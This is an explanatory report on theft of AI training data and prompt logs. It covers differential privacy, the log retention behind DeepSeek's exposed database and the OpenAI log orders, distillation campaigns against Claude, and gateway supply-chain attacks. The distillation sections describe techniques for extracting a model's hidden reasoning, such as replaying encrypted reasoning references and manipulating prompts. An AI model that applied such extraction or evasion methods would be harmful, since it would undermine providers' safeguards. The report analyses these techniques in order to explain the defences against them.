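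Developers usually protect individual training examples by changing how the model learns at each step. The training software calculates how each example would adjust the model's weights and caps the size of that adjustment. It then adds up the adjustments for a large batch and adds random noise. The model can still learn patterns shared by thousands of examples, but the noise should hide details such as one person's phone number.

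#### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from the start with differential privacy. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, a page or two of text.

An ε of 2 means that including a sequence can multiply the probability of any result by at most e², or about 7.4. Leaving aside the tiny δ, an attacker who starts out 50% sure that a sequence was in the training data can become at most 88% sure, and one who starts at 1% can reach about 7%. These limits hold against every possible attack, including those not yet invented. Real attacks usually fall well short of them. Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data to see whether it would continue with the next 50, and found no memorised text.

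This protection made VaultGemma less capable. Google judged it about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered about 11% of questions correctly, compared with about 40% for Gemma 3, Google's ordinary model of the same size. Other differences in training explain part of that gap, but some of it is unavoidable because the training method treats a fact that appears in only one or two documents the same way as a private detail. The method also needs very large batches to offset the noise it adds, which makes training more expensive.

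Larkfield could limit the loss of quality by starting from an ordinary model that already writes good English and using differential privacy only for the fine-tuning. The noise would then affect only what the model learns from the 50,000 conversations, not its general knowledge. Nearly all of the conversations share the house style, so the model should still learn it fairly well. On a managed service, though, Larkfield can do this only if the provider has built differential privacy into its training software.

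Larkfield would also have to choose the right unit for the guarantee. If it covers one conversation at ε = 2, the traveller who wrote in 12 times has a combined ε of up to 24. The odds could then shift by a factor of up to about 26 billion, which is too weak a limit to protect anyone. To cover all of a customer's conversations together, Larkfield would have to group them by customer and cap each customer's total influence on the model. That would mean adding more noise or using fewer conversations from the people who wrote most often.

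## Stored prompts and answers: DeepSeek's open database and the order on OpenAI's logs

Differential privacy and the other protections for a training set do nothing for the prompts that customers send once a model is in service. Providers keep many of those prompts, along with the answers, for days or weeks. How much a thief can take in one break-in depends on how much arrives each day and how long the provider keeps it:

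stored data = daily flow × days kept

If Larkfield's reply-drafting application handles 4,000 customer conversations a day and the provider keeps each one for 30 days, the provider's log holds about 120,000 conversations at any time, more than twice as many as Larkfield exported for fine-tuning. Cutting the period to seven days would reduce the total to 28,000, and zero data retention would leave the log empty.

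### How much the large providers could hold

In October 2025, OpenAI said its API was processing 6 billion tokens a minute. Google reported that its API was processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2026, up from 7 billion a year earlier, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Google's figure covers its own models and, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), counts customers' direct use of the API.

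| API | Tokens a minute | Tokens in 30 days | Text, at 4 bytes a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | 6 billion | 259 trillion | 1 petabyte |
| Google, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly 32 billion | About 1,380 trillion | 5.5 petabytes |

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so 30 days of OpenAI's traffic comes to about 17 times that model's training data, and 30 days of Google's to roughly 90 times. These are upper limits because they assume that every token is text and that the provider stores all of it for 30 days, which OpenAI does not do for customers with zero data retention.

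The amount of stored data also grows with traffic, even if the retention policy stays the same. If Google had always kept everything for 30 days, it would now hold more than four times as much as a year ago. To hold only as much as it did then, it would have to delete data after less than seven days.

Much of this traffic is repeated text, however. A language model processes each request separately, so an application usually resends the whole conversation each time. Suppose a coding agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each of its 50 steps adds another 1,000. By the end, the model has processed about 1.7 million tokens, but the session contains only 60,000 tokens of distinct text. If all of OpenAI's traffic were this repetitive, a 30-day log would hold about 9 trillion tokens of distinct text, which is less than Llama 3.1's training data.

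Real traffic seems to be repetitive. Stripe's *What 3.13 quadrillion tokens processed on OpenRouter show about the AI economy* covers a year of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. The 209 billion requests averaged about 15,000 tokens each, or some 11,000 words, and few people type that much into a chat box. OpenAI also discounts repeated text. In August 2026 it charged $5 per million tokens for new input to GPT-5.5 and 50 cents per million for input it had recently processed, according to ChangeRadar's *OpenAI*. The Decoder argues that token totals mostly measure computing effort rather than real use.

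Repetition makes the store less valuable per gigabyte, but it could also make the theft easier, because a thief could copy only the distinct text. Over a 10-gigabit connection, copying a petabyte takes more than nine days, long enough for someone to notice, while 9 trillion distinct tokens take about eight hours. The thief would first have to remove the repeats inside the provider's own systems, which is a large job.

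### Why the records are worth stealing

Anyone training a model can download plenty of public text, but records of what people ask models to do at work and which answers they accept are harder to get. When a Larkfield employee tells the model that the excess is £150, not £100, and gets a corrected letter, the log contains a bad answer, the reason it was bad and a better one. Developers pay people to produce comparisons like this. A coding agent's trace may also show whether the finished program passed its tests, so nobody has to grade the answer by hand.

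Logs also contain private source code, draft contracts and other writing that has never been on the public web. A rival would still have to do a lot of sorting, because many conversations are trivial and many users leave without indicating whether the answer was good. A rival who trains on the answers may also copy the mistakes of the model that wrote them.

A spy needs far less data. Suppose 2,000 employees of an aircraft maker each send 20 prompts a day, and each exchange adds 500 tokens of new text. In 30 days, that adds up to 600 million tokens, or 2.4 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The prompts might include the company's planned bid for a contract. Even a question can reveal a problem, as when an engineer asks how to stop a wing part from cracking.

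The spy has to find the right company's prompts among everyone else's. This is easy if the log labels each request with the customer's account, but most of the chats stolen from Notion had no such label.

### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with R1, a reasoning model that was unusually cheap to use. Researchers at the cloud security company Wiz checked how well DeepSeek had protected its systems from outsiders. They found about 30 of its web addresses open to the internet, most of them harmless pages such as the chatbot and the API's documentation. Within minutes they also found that two of the addresses led to a database that let anyone run commands without a password.

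The database used ClickHouse, software that many companies use to store logs. One table held more than a million log entries dating back to 6 January. They included users' chats and API keys in plain text, along with details of DeepSeek's internal systems. An intruder would have had full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server. Wiz did not test this, because it limited itself to listing what the database contained.

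Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly secured the database. In its account, Wiz does not explain how DeepSeek did this or say when the exposure began. Fortune (2025) reported the discovery on 31 January, so if the database had been open since its oldest entry, the exposure lasted a little over three weeks. It could have been shorter if someone opened the database later, or longer if DeepSeek routinely deleted old entries.

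CPO Magazine reported no clear sign of abuse but said others could well have found the database before Wiz, since a standard scan was enough to find it. Only DeepSeek's own connection records, if it kept them, could show whether anyone did.

The database probably held only a small part of DeepSeek's traffic. A million entries in three and a half weeks is about 40,000 a day, but the company's chatbot had millions of users by the end of January, and a single conversation can produce several entries. One of the two addresses began with "dev", a common label for a development system. Engineers often guard such systems less carefully than the live service, even when they contain real users' data.

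A password or a firewall rule that admitted only DeepSeek's own network would have closed this route. Both are easy to set up, but noticing that one is missing is harder, because an engineer can open a database for testing and forget to close it. A company can catch this by regularly scanning its own addresses from outside, as Wiz scanned DeepSeek's. Keeping the logs for less time would have exposed fewer chats, but even one day's log can contain API keys that still work.

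### The order to keep OpenAI's logs

A provider does not always decide how long it keeps its logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, claiming that they infringed its copyright by using its articles to build their models. Other publishers brought similar cases, which a federal court in New York is handling together. The publishers wanted to see ChatGPT's logs because an answer that reproduces an article could itself infringe copyright. They alleged that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of those logs since the day the Times sued.

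On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete and to store them separately. The order applied to chats that users had deleted and to API content that OpenAI would normally delete within 30 days, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). API customers with zero data retention were exempt because OpenAI had not stored their prompts. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu were also exempt. The order did cover an ordinary API customer like Larkfield, even if it had promised its travellers that their data would be deleted.

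OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. It argued that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, that the deleted ones were few and would add nothing new, and that the publishers had not begun to analyse those it had kept. It also cited the engineering work involved and its users' privacy.

Wang refused the request on 16 May. The *Order* (2025) repeated an example Wang had given in January, of a user who uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence. "Isn't that directly the problem?" Wang had asked. If people who misuse the service are more likely to delete their chats, a sample of the remaining chats will make misuse look rarer than it is.

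How much this matters depends on how many chats users delete. Suppose one surviving chat in 1,000 reproduces a news article, and one deleted chat in 100 does. If users delete 1% of their chats, the true rate is 1.09 in 1,000, close to the rate in the surviving chats. If they delete 30%, the true rate is 3.7 in 1,000, almost four times that rate. OpenAI and the publishers disagreed about the share of chats that users delete, so Wang had some reason to order the logs preserved until they could establish it. But a random sample of the deleted chats could also have answered the question, and would have affected far fewer people.

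The broad order lasted four and a half months. On 9 October the court approved an agreement that ended, as of 26 September, OpenAI's duty to preserve new data, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving the outputs of certain accounts the two sides agreed on, as MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported.

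OpenAI describes the remaining store as data from April to September 2025. The data probably starts in April because of the 30-day rule, under which content from mid-April was just reaching its deletion date when Wang issued the order. Mid-April to 26 September is 166 days, so with steady traffic OpenAI would have ended up with about five and a half times as much API data as under its normal policy, before removing the European data.

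OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can open the store. This should make it harder to steal from than an ordinary log, which engineers and monitoring software use every day. Still, customers who relied on the 30-day limit had data in the store that OpenAI would otherwise have deleted under its own policy.

Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought the order put OpenAI at a serious disadvantage because API customers might move to providers whose retention terms a court had not overridden. Moving would have helped only until someone sued the new provider, since any provider that operates in the United States is subject to similar orders. In its own policy, OpenAI promises to delete data "unless we are legally required" to keep it.

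### The dispute over 20 million conversations

Preserving logs is less intrusive than handing them over. In May 2025 the Times asked for 1.4 billion ChatGPT conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The dispute eventually narrowed to a sample of 20 million, at most a thousandth of the tens of billions OpenAI was keeping.

OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It argued mainly that nearly all the others belonged to people with no connection to the lawsuit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reported that the publishers wanted the whole sample so they could inspect how people use ChatGPT to produce the answers the publishers complain about.

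Wang sided with the publishers on 7 November and in December refused to reconsider. Wang found that OpenAI had not shown how its users' privacy was at risk, since OpenAI would first remove identifying details and a protective order restricted what the publishers could do with the data. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026. Stein found Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

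The publishers had the better argument about evidence. Measuring how often ChatGPT reproduces articles requires counting all conversations, including those in which it does not. A search run by OpenAI would also find only what matched its search terms, and could easily miss a close paraphrase.

OpenAI's privacy concern was more serious than the rulings suggest. Software can remove names and phone numbers, but a person who describes a rare illness and a dispute with an employer may still be recognisable. In 20 million conversations, an error in one of every 10,000 leaves 2,000 people exposed. The access controls therefore matter more than the redaction. OpenAI says it has complied with the order and that its controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing material that is not directly relevant.

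In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs, from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and for concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their work, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They claim that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable, according to CADE's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case*. OpenAI accuses the Times of "aggressive and unreasonable litigation tactics". In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the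 copyright claims without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

Nobody has reported a theft from any of these stores. But the lawsuit has created extra copies of private conversations, and both sides now have to guard them. Maatman and colleagues, who are lawyers, advise AI companies to build systems that can pause deletion for particular users, regions or products. A provider that can do this is more likely to persuade a judge to accept a narrow order. They also suggest recording the cost of preservation, because judges respond better to figures than to general complaints about the burden.

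### What providers keep

Paid API traffic generally has better protection than consumer chats. By default, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not train their models on what paying API customers send. They differ more in how long they store it.

| Service | What it keeps by default | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Abuse-monitoring logs, for up to 30 days | Legal orders; features that store conversations or files for the customer |
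| Anthropic's API, 2025 terms | Prompts and answers, for at most 30 days | Up to two years if a request appears to break the usage rules |
| Google's paid Gemini API, 2025 terms | Prompts and answers, for 55 days, to detect abuse | On the free version, Google could also use prompts to improve its products |
| Microsoft's Foundry | A sample of requests, if software detects possible abuse | Approved employees can read individual requests |
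| Fireworks, open models | No prompts or answers | Customers can opt in to storage |

A developer at Larkfield might test an idea with a free key for Google's API and a few hundred real conversations, and could easily overlook that those conversations would then be under terms the company's legal department had not approved.

Zero data retention has exceptions. OpenAI's terms in 2025 allowed it to keep an image for human review if its software identified possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic kept the results of its automatic safety checks, though not normally the text. These exceptions affect very few ordinary requests. OpenAI's option also does not cover uploaded training files, which is a larger gap for Larkfield.

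Customers usually have to ask for zero data retention, and the provider has to agree. The arrangement applies only to the provider's copy of the text. If Larkfield's own application logs every prompt, or if Larkfield buys access through a reseller that keeps its customers' prompts, a thief can take the text from there. Apple and Google have tried systems that are meant to process prompts without leaving logs that the operator can read.

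### What deletion costs

Providers keep logs partly because some abuse is visible only over time. One request to continue a novel looks innocent, but 5,000 slightly altered versions of it look suspicious. If an account makes 100 attempts a day, a 30-day log would contain 3,000 of them and a seven-day log 700, and either should be enough for an investigator to recognise the pattern. Without a log, the provider has to judge each request as it arrives.

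A provider can still count requests and record the results of automatic checks without storing the text. These records would reveal an account that triggers the safeguards 100 times a day. They would be much less useful against someone who spreads harmless-looking requests across many accounts, because investigators link such accounts partly by comparing their prompts. Storing hashes of the prompts would reveal only exact repeats.

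Deletion also makes faults harder to find. If a traveller complains that Larkfield quoted the wrong excess three weeks ago, an engineer without the original prompt cannot tell whether the model made a mistake or the application sent it the wrong policy. Running a similar request again may not help, because models can give different answers to the same question and the provider may have updated the model since.

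Larkfield could handle this by choosing zero data retention at the provider and keeping its own short log, with names, policy numbers and credentials removed. It would then control who can read the log and when to delete it. It would also have to protect the log, and a small company may be worse at that than OpenAI or Google. Keeping the full text of only one conversation in 100 would cut the risk much further and still show engineers most recurring faults, but the log would probably not include the conversation the traveller complained about.

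## Training rival models on Claude's answers

A rival can collect a model's answers without stealing the provider's logs, by opening accounts, sending questions and saving the replies. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

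### What distillation is normally for

In distillation, a developer has one model (the teacher) answer a set of questions, then fine-tunes another (the student) on the answers until it responds in much the same way. Distillation transfers the teacher's skills to the student, whereas extraction recovers the text the teacher was trained on.

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Developers use it to turn their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open-weight models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own larger models, according to its January 2025 paper on R1. Larkfield, an insurer, could have a large model draft 50,000 replies and train a cheap model on them. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from training competing models on Claude's answers, but a model that drafts an insurer's replies would probably not count as one.

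### The three campaigns

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the three companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access using networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, the network opened another.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after |
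|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and safe answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, use of computers and images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and the use of software tools |

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest and the most varied. In some prompts, DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked for the reasoning that might have led to it. In others, it had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours the ones that score well. DeepSeek also asked Claude to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders in ways that would get past censors, probably to teach its own models to steer away from those subjects.

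Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions. It relied on network addresses, signs of shared infrastructure, and request metadata. It traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. The timing of MiniMax's campaign also fitted the company's published product plans. Anthropic found that campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

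The link to named employees is the strongest evidence here. The quick switch is weaker evidence, since any reseller's customers might want the newest model. Anthropic has not published the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the match, although Anthropic says that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. The evidence also shows who asked the questions more clearly than it shows what they did with the answers.

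*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the accusations in Fortune the next day and included no response from any of the three companies.

### What 16 million exchanges could teach a model

Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. A Larkfield employee who sends 50 prompts a day would pass that in under three weeks. Some of the accounts were probably much busier than average, but a usage limit low enough to stop the rest would also stop ordinary customers.

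If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, the three companies collected roughly 33 billion tokens. The total would be 8 billion at 500 tokens an answer and 83 billion at 5,000. Even 83 billion is under 1% of the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3.1, so Claude's answers could not have replaced the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns language and general knowledge.

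The later stages of training need far less data. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples for its small models. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges with Claude are about 16 times that number, so MiniMax could have discarded nine answers in ten and still had more examples than DeepSeek used. Moonshot's exchanges are about four times the 800,000. DeepSeek's own exchanges with Claude are less than a fifth of it, or about 300 million tokens, which is the main reason to doubt that its campaign made much difference.

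A small set of good examples can still be useful. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues markedly improved an open-weight model's mathematics with only 1,000 worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. Token counts are also a poor measure of grading, because a useful grade can be a single number. But 150,000 grades would last only 300 steps in a reinforcement learning run that scores 500 answers per step, unless DeepSeek used them to train its own grader.

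The data was also cheap compared with the computing power that American developers use to train their models, on which they spend billions of dollars. Anthropic's list price for output from its Opus models in early 2026 was $25 per million tokens, so 33 billion tokens would cost about $825,000.

### Larger campaigns since February

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them, totaling about 190 million exchanges. One of the five was Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, which makes the model that Hugging Face used to investigate an intrusion into its own systems.

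| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These figures weaken the argument that DeepSeek's use of Claude was too small to matter. In July, DeepSeek was sending as many requests every four or five hours as Anthropic had counted in DeepSeek's whole February campaign. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already accused Alibaba, in a June letter to US senators, of nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June. The two Alibaba figures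 cover overlapping periods, so they cannot be added together. Better detection may account for some of the increase since February.

Anthropic found that some of this traffic consisted of requests from Moonshot's own customers rather than questions written for training. Moonshot forwarded these requests to Claude and showed customers Claude's answers as if they came from its Kimi model. It saved at least some of these exchanges, which gave it real questions paired with a stronger model's answers. In one ten-day period, it relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six a day per account.

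DeepSeek did the same with selected customers who used coding tools, and Xiaomi replayed its customers' saved sessions through Claude. The relayed requests contained names, company documents and working credentials, including some for a Russian government database. If Larkfield had drafted its replies with one of these models, its travellers' medical details could have gone to a Chinese company and then to an American one without Larkfield knowing about either transfer.

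OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models automatically and had used third-party routers to hide where the requests came from. Google saw attempts to distil Gemini increase over the preceding year. One attempt involved about 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

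On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort, first seen in early July, to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) noted that the company "did not offer hard evidence". Anthropic had accused Moonshot of targeting Claude's hidden reasoning in the same month. The two accounts support each other to some extent, though both companies compete with Moonshot.

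### Finding one customer behind thousands of accounts

A single distillation prompt can look harmless. Anthropic's example asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, which an ordinary business might also want. The prompt becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all testing the same narrow skill.

Repetition alone is weak evidence, because ordinary applications also send repetitive requests. Larkfield's application sends the same instructions every time, but Larkfield has one account and one payment card, and its traffic rises and falls with its travellers' problems. Providers therefore look for links between accounts as well. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, as though a program were dividing one queue of work among them. Once a provider has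 linked accounts to one organisation, it can ban them all together, which disrupts the organisation more than removing them one at a time.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which suggests further signs to watch for. One is a new account that immediately reaches its usage limit. Distillers also save money by buying personal subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, so another sign is a personal subscription with as much traffic as a large business.

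Providers find it hard to avoid flagging honest accounts when fraudulent ones are rare. Suppose a provider has 10 million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, and its software catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so nearly a third of the flagged accounts would be honest. Requiring several signs at once before flagging an account would reduce these mistakes but let more distillers through.

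### What identity checks add

Anthropic can now require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. In February, it also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types fraudsters had exploited most often.

These checks make each replacement account more expensive. If a false identity that passes them costs $20, replacing 24,000 accounts would cost $480,000, more than half the estimated list price of the answers. That expense would be a nuisance to a large company but would probably not stop it.

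Distillers can also avoid the checks by using a stolen API key from a customer who has already passed them, or by hiding behind another business. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company that did not disclose its link to MiniMax, apparently to collect other people's exchanges with American models. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, noted that buying conversations from third parties is harder to stop than a direct attack because the buyer never needs an account.

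Identity checks require honest customers to hand over documents, which someone must then protect. A check that takes a large company an afternoon can shut out a student who has no suitable document.

### Hiding the model's reasoning

Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer. This reasoning is especially valuable to someone training a rival model, because the rival can learn the steps as well as the result. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning. The API also returns a coded reference to the full reasoning so that Claude can use it when the conversation continues.

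Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way around this by saving the references, presenting them in new sessions and getting Claude to turn them back into full reasoning. The attackers who targeted OpenAI also manipulated the model, without needing to break its encryption. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions and messages that come before Claude's reasoning. Such changes are a common way to make the model reveal that reasoning.

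A distiller can also ask the model to explain its reasoning in the answer itself. Alibaba got Claude to do this by adding an instruction to every request. A provider cannot refuse all such requests, because honest users want explanations too. If Larkfield's model quotes the wrong excess, a summary of its reasoning may leave out the step where it went wrong. Developers whose software shortens old messages to save money may also have to redesign it if they can no longer edit the conversation.

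The three US agencies recommend that providers subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, which is a more troubling defence. A distiller who doesn't notice will train on worse data, but an honest customer flagged by mistake will also get worse answers, with no error message. If that customer is an insurer or a hospital, a ban would be safer, because the customer would know about it. The agencies report that Chinese companies already test the answers they collect for such countermeasures.

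### Whether the defences work

The best evidence that safeguards can prevent distillation comes from Zhipu's attempt to distil Claude Fable's hacking skills. Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking made the attempt so difficult that Zhipu gave up. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

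When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to a second group. Another company tried more than 12,000 ways of getting Claude to reveal its reasoning. Nearly all failed, but the company used the few that worked in a larger attack.

Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. Restricting access seems to protect a model, but the company loses most of the customers who would pay for it. Nobody outside the companies has measured how much distillation the defences prevent for models on general sale, and Anthropic's count of campaigns includes only those it has found.

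### Theft or breach of contract

Those who call the campaigns theft point to the fraud and to the money the victims spent. They also see a security threat. Anthropic argues that its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model, which could help someone attack computers or develop a biological weapon. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, warned that distillation lets Chinese developers lock in gains just as AI may begin to speed up AI research.

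The main concern about distillation is that it gives Chinese developers a capable model sooner. The lack of Anthropic's safeguards is a lesser concern, because a Chinese model built without Claude would lack them too, and its makers could add their own in either case.

It is uncertain how much time distillation saves the Chinese companies. The three agencies call it the core of the companies' strategy. Just Security also favours a strong response, but acknowledges that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, conceded in April that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Lawfare reported that trouble with Huawei's chips significantly delayed DeepSeek's V4 model, so access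 to answers from American models has not removed the need for computing power. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the companies collected. This makes a real benefit plausible, especially for the larger campaigns, but does not show how good the Chinese models would have been without Claude.

Critics of the accusation say Anthropic is complaining about something it has done itself. In September 2025, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries, and it has faced a separate case over copying content from Reddit. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, calling the charges an attempt to "kick away the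 ladder". Tian pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation. Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime as one of the companies distilling Claude.

In the authors' case, the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, and the settlement concerned the pirated copies. This distinction suggests that a distiller's clearest wrong is how it gets the answers. Using a stolen credit card or API key is theft by any ordinary standard. Opening an account under a false name is at least a breach of contract, and according to Just Security, US laws against unauthorised computer access might also cover it. It is less clear whether the answers themselves are protected, because courts have not settled whether they can be trade secrets.

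The campaigns count as training-data theft under this report's definition, since the companies took valuable training data without permission. The term arguably fits the relayed conversations even better. Anthropic's terms had at least forbidden this use of its answers, whereas the customers of Moonshot and DeepSeek probably didn't know that anyone was sending their documents abroad.

### Private companies and the Chinese state

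All the published evidence about who sent the requests concerns companies. The three agencies added that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but published no evidence for this. Awareness would also not mean that the government ordered the campaigns.

The agencies' account contains at least one chronological error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025, but GPT-5 did not come out until that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September. The error does not disprove the wider accusation, but it is a reason to ask for the evidence.

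The evidence that the Chinese military uses the resulting models is stronger. Just Security cites dozens of military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. Anthropic also found a user, probably linked to the military, who had given Moonshot's model surveillance footage of one person in Chengdu. Military use makes the models' abilities a US security concern, whoever ordered the distillation. But Moonshot forwarded that user's request to Claude, which meant sending it to an American company. A state in close control of the campaign would probably not have allowed that.

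Some reporting has blurred the distinction between China and entities based there. In his memorandum of 23 April, Kratsios accused "foreign entities, principally based in China", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*, but headline writers accused China itself. The Chinese embassy called the charge "pure slander".

### The American response

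In the April memorandum, Kratsios promised to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate their defences, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. The State Department then asked its diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reported. In July the White House accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Claude Fable to build its Kimi K3 model, according to Johnson's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

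Cooperation matters because a distiller can divide its requests among several providers, so each sees only a small part of the campaign. Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities, and the September advisory urged more sharing. This reduces customers' privacy if the signs include their prompts or payment details. Companies could limit the privacy loss by exchanging network addresses and descriptions of prompt patterns instead.

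Congress has done less. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act had not passed by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) called for its adoption and for export restrictions on the companies involved. A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models.

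Just Security proposes going further in stages, from export restrictions to sanctions that would cut the companies off from American business. It recommends setting clear conditions for lifting each measure, because China could retaliate by restricting rare-earth exports. Martindale reported that by mid-September China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

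## Gateways and resellers: LiteLLM, Mercor and 302.ai

The proxy networks that Chinese companies used to reach Claude are one kind of gateway. Many ordinary businesses also send their prompts, answers and credentials through a gateway between their software and the model providers. In March 2026 criminals planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway. An intruder then stole data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI developers.

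### Why a gateway holds so much

Suppose Larkfield runs five applications that each use models from three providers. Without a gateway, its engineers have to build three connections into every application and may have to manage 15 keys. A gateway accepts requests from all five applications in one format, holds the three provider keys and chooses the model. It can also try another provider if one fails, and track what each application spends. FutureSearch, whose AI product does research for its users, uses LiteLLM to balance quality, speed and cost across many providers, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

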